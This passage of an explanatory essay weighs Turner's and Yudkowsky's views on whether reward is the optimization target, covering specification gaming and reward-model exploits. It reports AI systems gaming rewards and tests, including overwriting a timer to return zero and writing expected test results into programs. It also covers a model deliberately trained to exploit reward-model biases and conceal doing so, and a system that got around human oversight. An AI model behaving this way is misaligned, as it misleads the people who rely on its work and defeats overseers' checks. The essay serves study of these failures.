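As reports of reward hacking accumulated, people asked Turner whether they refuted the essay. Turner replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, an AI pursues the score for its own sake, for example by tampering with it or by searching for the input its reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended solution that happens to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program. Turner thinks nearly all the recorded cases are specification gaming. When Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward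 function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner conceded one mistake, acknowledging that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

Under this division, padding, goblins and persuasive falsehoods all count as specification gaming. Turner doesn't dispute that they happen. They are evidence that a training process found high-scoring behaviour, but not that a model searched for it.

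Edge instantiation may require only a process that selects for high reward, even if the policy itself doesn't pursue reward. A commenter on the 2022 essay agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything, but noted that developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. Best-of-n is a simpler case because it picks the highest-scoring answer, though only from the drafts it has. When Gao and colleagues selected the best of 30,000 answers to a riddle and got "a pothole", the policy hadn't learned anything, and no part of the system wanted a high score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems likewise require only that something keeps raising the proxy.

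This reply preserves *selection by score* but weakens the link to Yudkowsky's forecast, because "stronger search" can mean two things. Developers can search harder during training, by sampling more drafts or training for more steps, or the finished agent can search harder by itself, as Yudkowsky expects it to do when it gains new abilities. In the second case, an agent with a utility function would look again for the highest-scoring outcome and might find a worse one. A policy that had learned to pad its answers would just keep padding them, so on Turner's account a released model's exploits should stay roughly as training left them until someone trains it again.

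In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Davis's two characters disagree about how long this will last. Simplicia says that a language model isn't an agent that uses a model of the world, because the model is all there is. Doomimir answers, "For now." He predicts that any system capable of powerful reasoning will need a general search method that it can apply to different goals, and that training will favour such systems.

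*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that makes plans to satisfy its desires while a second algorithm keeps adjusting those desires to predict reward. The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may learn to force people to give good feedback. Switching off the adjustment would limit this, but the AI's desires might then not extend sensibly to new situations. Turner's argument is much less reassuring about a system like this than about today's language models.

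### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic deliberately built a language model that acts on its beliefs about what reward models like, for an auditing exercise in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later repeated the work with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

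The researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then generated several responses to each prompt, some with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. Another language model counted how many biases each response could have exploited and how many it did exploit. The researchers trained Llama to prefer responses with high counts to those with low counts, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. This stage covered 46 of the biases and left out 5 others. A final stage taught Llama to hide what it was doing.

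They tested the result with 100 prompts for each of five trained biases and each of the five held-out ones. DPO raised the rate of exploitation for both groups, and the final stage didn't reduce it. When asked to explain photosynthesis, one version of the model gave its efficiency as a percentage and again as odds, recommended documentaries, and urged the user to stay informed.

The held-out result matters most because the model had read about those five biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It seems to have learned a general rule, to do whatever reward models are said to like, and applied it to preferences it knew only from the documents. Such a model can keep doing this after release without access to a reward model, because it has its own beliefs about what reward models like.

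Two other results suggest that the rule was fragile. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They also gave the DPO-trained model news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, and then asked about an unrelated article. If the model had learned to do whatever reward models score highly, it should follow the preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to, say, an academic reviewer. The difference was small and within the margin of error for the Llama model, but it grew by 11 percentage points over training in the earlier version, which was built on Anthropic's Haiku.

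A model built in this way shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it, because Sheshadri and colleagues supplied the beliefs, asked for the exploitation and rewarded it. The exploitation was also much less extreme than searching for the recipe with the highest possible score. For example, the model put chocolate in a dish that didn't need it.

Whether exploitation spreads without such help may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed automatic checker, trained models to exploit some of the flaws, and tested them on others. Qwen models got better at exploiting the new flaws only when explicitly asked to cheat, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models got better with or without such a request.

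### Normal faces and the most face-like image

A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before any reward training begins. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has used image generators to argue that such learning works better than Yudkowsky expected. Generators trained on photographs produce normal-looking faces with nothing important missing, even though faces are complicated and nobody could write down exactly what makes an image a face. Perhaps a machine could learn human values equally well.

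Turner has made a related point about *Magical Categories*, after asking a language model about the molecular smiley faces it describes. The model correctly classified these as not what people wanted, although nobody had given it labelled examples of them.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied to Grace that one should ask such a system for the most face-like image possible. In the discussion that followed, one participant set a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face. Another answered that this was the wrong test, because someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which might be a single word. The scorer therefore has to be accurate on essays that nobody has written yet.

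The two positions can be related by an exponent, s. Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces image x, and let q(x) be a recognizer's estimate of the probability that x is a face. By Bayes' rule, weighting each image by p(x) × q(x) gives faces in their natural proportions. Weighting by p(x) × q(x)^s with a larger s favours images with higher q(x), and as s grows without limit, only those with the highest q(x) remain.

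Suppose the recognizer gives a normal face a probability of 0.9 and an odd pattern a probability of almost 1, but the generator produces the odd pattern a million times less often. At s = 1, the pattern is still about 900,000 times rarer than the face. At s = 131 they are about equally common, and at s = 200 the pattern is about 1,400 times more common. Grace's normal faces correspond to a low s, and Soares's most face-like image to a very high one.

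The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(reward/β) in place of q(x)^s. If the reward were the log of q(x), then 1/β would be s. A KL penalty therefore puts the policy somewhere between sampling typical text and maximizing the reward, and β determines which it is closer to.

This gives Grace's side a strong case against some exploits. In the gibberish study, strings from the more successful search scored an average of 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. At β = 1, that advantage would multiply the strings' odds by roughly 260 billion, far too little to offset the improbability of 2,000 unrelated tokens in a row. The protection is much weaker against persuasive falsehoods, which already read like ordinary text.

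A network's ability to recognize a concept also doesn't guarantee that its scores will reflect that concept. The Skywork reward model began as a language model, which can tell a story about a dog from a list of code fragments, but after further training it gave the fragments a higher score. Turner's test shows that a model can extend a human concept correctly when someone asks it a question. It doesn't show whether a model's scores stay accurate when something searches for high ones.

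Staying close to human text also has a drawback, because people want AI to do things that nobody has done. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Observers wondered whether the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped to win the game. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own.

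A heavy penalty for unusual moves would have discouraged both discoveries. They were real improvements because the designers rewarded the program for what they wanted, which was winning at Go. A learned reward model scores some outputs wrongly, so a policy free to move far from human examples may find exploits along with improvements. The protection described in Grace's argument will shrink if developers loosen the penalty to get more original work.

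### Scores for text and scores for actions

The tiny smiling faces would be a disaster because they would use up matter that people need. The response that a reward model scores highest for a prompt is a string of limited length, which does no harm even if it is complete nonsense. Text can still affect the world, as GPT-4o's flattery did, but only when a reader acts on it.

This difference matters less when a model's outputs are actions. An agent that runs commands, edits files or spends money competes with its users for limited resources, so it comes closer than a chatbot to meeting the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

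Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, 16 of them newly recorded from the researchers involved. In one, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success, and in another, a system got around human oversight of a physical task. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large networks behind current assistants, haven't solved the problem and can make it worse. They chose cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. The collection also isn't specifically about learned reward models, since many of the cases involve objectives that designers specified badly.

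A commenter on Turner's later post described an AI that was told to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. Zero is the most extreme running time possible, and it isn't what someone asking for a faster function wants. But this goal was stated in the prompt rather than learned from comparisons.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two things that such examples tend to mix. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores well. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies. Most of the evidence about reward models concerns misspecified-reward exploitation, while the overwritten timer is an example of task gaming.

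In task gaming, unlike in padding, the released model does the searching, as Yudkowsky's agent does. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems usually came across their exploits by accident, while recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and carry out exploits in several steps.

Another commenter on Turner's post thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do, in a weak sense, want to have solved the task, but that their idea of solving it is closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended. On this view, reward training could teach a model to game tasks in general. The model would then look for extremes of whatever goal it is given, even with no reward model present. That would restore much of Yudkowsky's argument, but it is an interpretation of the models' behaviour, which could also come from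 other motives.

The evidence doesn't yet include an agent that takes an extreme action because a learned score rated it highly. The robots in *CRITICHACK* come closest, but they only opened the wrong drawer more often. So far, extreme results have come mainly from stated goals and from learned scores for text, while learned scores for physical actions have produced milder failures.

### Visible failures and a forecast that is hard to refute

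OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days, and it stopped the robot hand's trick by adding white lines to the scene. Developers may soon catch more problems before training starts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model looks for trends in samples and proposes biases that a reward model may have, without anyone first training a policy to exploit them. The procedure describes biases in ordinary language, so it is better suited to finding a preference for length or flattery than a preference for strings like "Enumeration" and "Concat".

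Developers don't always reverse these failures completely. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins, so the habit passed to that model. Developers also can't reverse a failure they haven't noticed, which is the main worry about falsehoods that persuade raters. Still, they could study every exploit they have described publicly, and could reduce most of them.

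Yudkowsky expects early failures to look easy to patch, so the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove. A supporter could attribute a failed repair to the nearest unblocked strategy, and dismiss a successful one by saying the system was too weak to count.

Anyone who counts a failed repair as support for edge instantiation must count a lasting one as evidence against it, if only slightly. Suppose the hypothesis implies that 90% of repairs to present models will hold, while a sceptic expects 95%. If ten repairs in a row hold, the odds on the hypothesis fall by a factor of (0.90/0.95)^10, or about 0.58, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 37%. One failed repair would double the odds, because its probability is 10% under the hypothesis and 5% under the sceptic's view. If both sides expected 95% of repairs to hold, neither a failed repair nor a lasting one would be evidence for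 or against the hypothesis.

Davis's characters argue about the same difficulty. Simplicia asks whether people could test any prediction based on Doomimir's view, and he replies that they may not be able to without dying. A con man may pay back five dollars because he hopes for a larger loan, so repaying the small sum doesn't prove he is honest. Doomimir adds that it is easier to predict where powerful AI ends up than what happens on the way.

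The con man analogy explains why a system with a plan might behave well while it is weak. Edge instantiation in a reward model involves no plan, and so no motive to wait. If nonsense has the highest score, a stronger search should tend to find it. So the part of the hypothesis about learned scores can be tested now, even if Doomimir is right about deceptive agents.

One way to test the hypothesis is to repair a reward model against a search of a certain size, then attack it with different searches ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. It would be evidence for the hypothesis if each larger search found a new extreme, and evidence against it if the worst response found were no worse than before. Bukharin and colleagues' repair worked against the search it was designed for, but they didn't try a much larger one. The test would have to examine the responses the searches find, because Lamparth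 and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a repair succeeded or moved the problem elsewhere.

Researchers could also compare generations of models. Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found no clear sign that larger policies exploit a reward model more, which is slight evidence against the forecast. Their largest policies had 6 and 8 billion parameters, though, and size is only one part of capability. A similar experiment could give trained agents tools they never had in training. The agents should mostly keep their old habits if Turner is right, but at least some should switch to a strange new option that scores higher if Yudkowsky is right.

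Predictions would mean more if people made them before seeing the results. Simplicia mentions an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. She says the failure isn't surprising given the training, and Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it. The same question applies to him, because someone who believes in edge instantiation should be able to say in advance which feature will take an extreme value, or at least how strong a search has to be before the absence of an extreme value counts as a failed prediction.

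Turner has said he would accept that he was wrong about reward if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that tampered with its reward signal and chose a higher signal over finishing its task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks and without instructions to do so. Yudkowsky's entry on edge instantiation sets no such threshold. Without one, a long run of successful repairs can lower confidence in the forecast, but its defenders can always say that the systems were still too weak.
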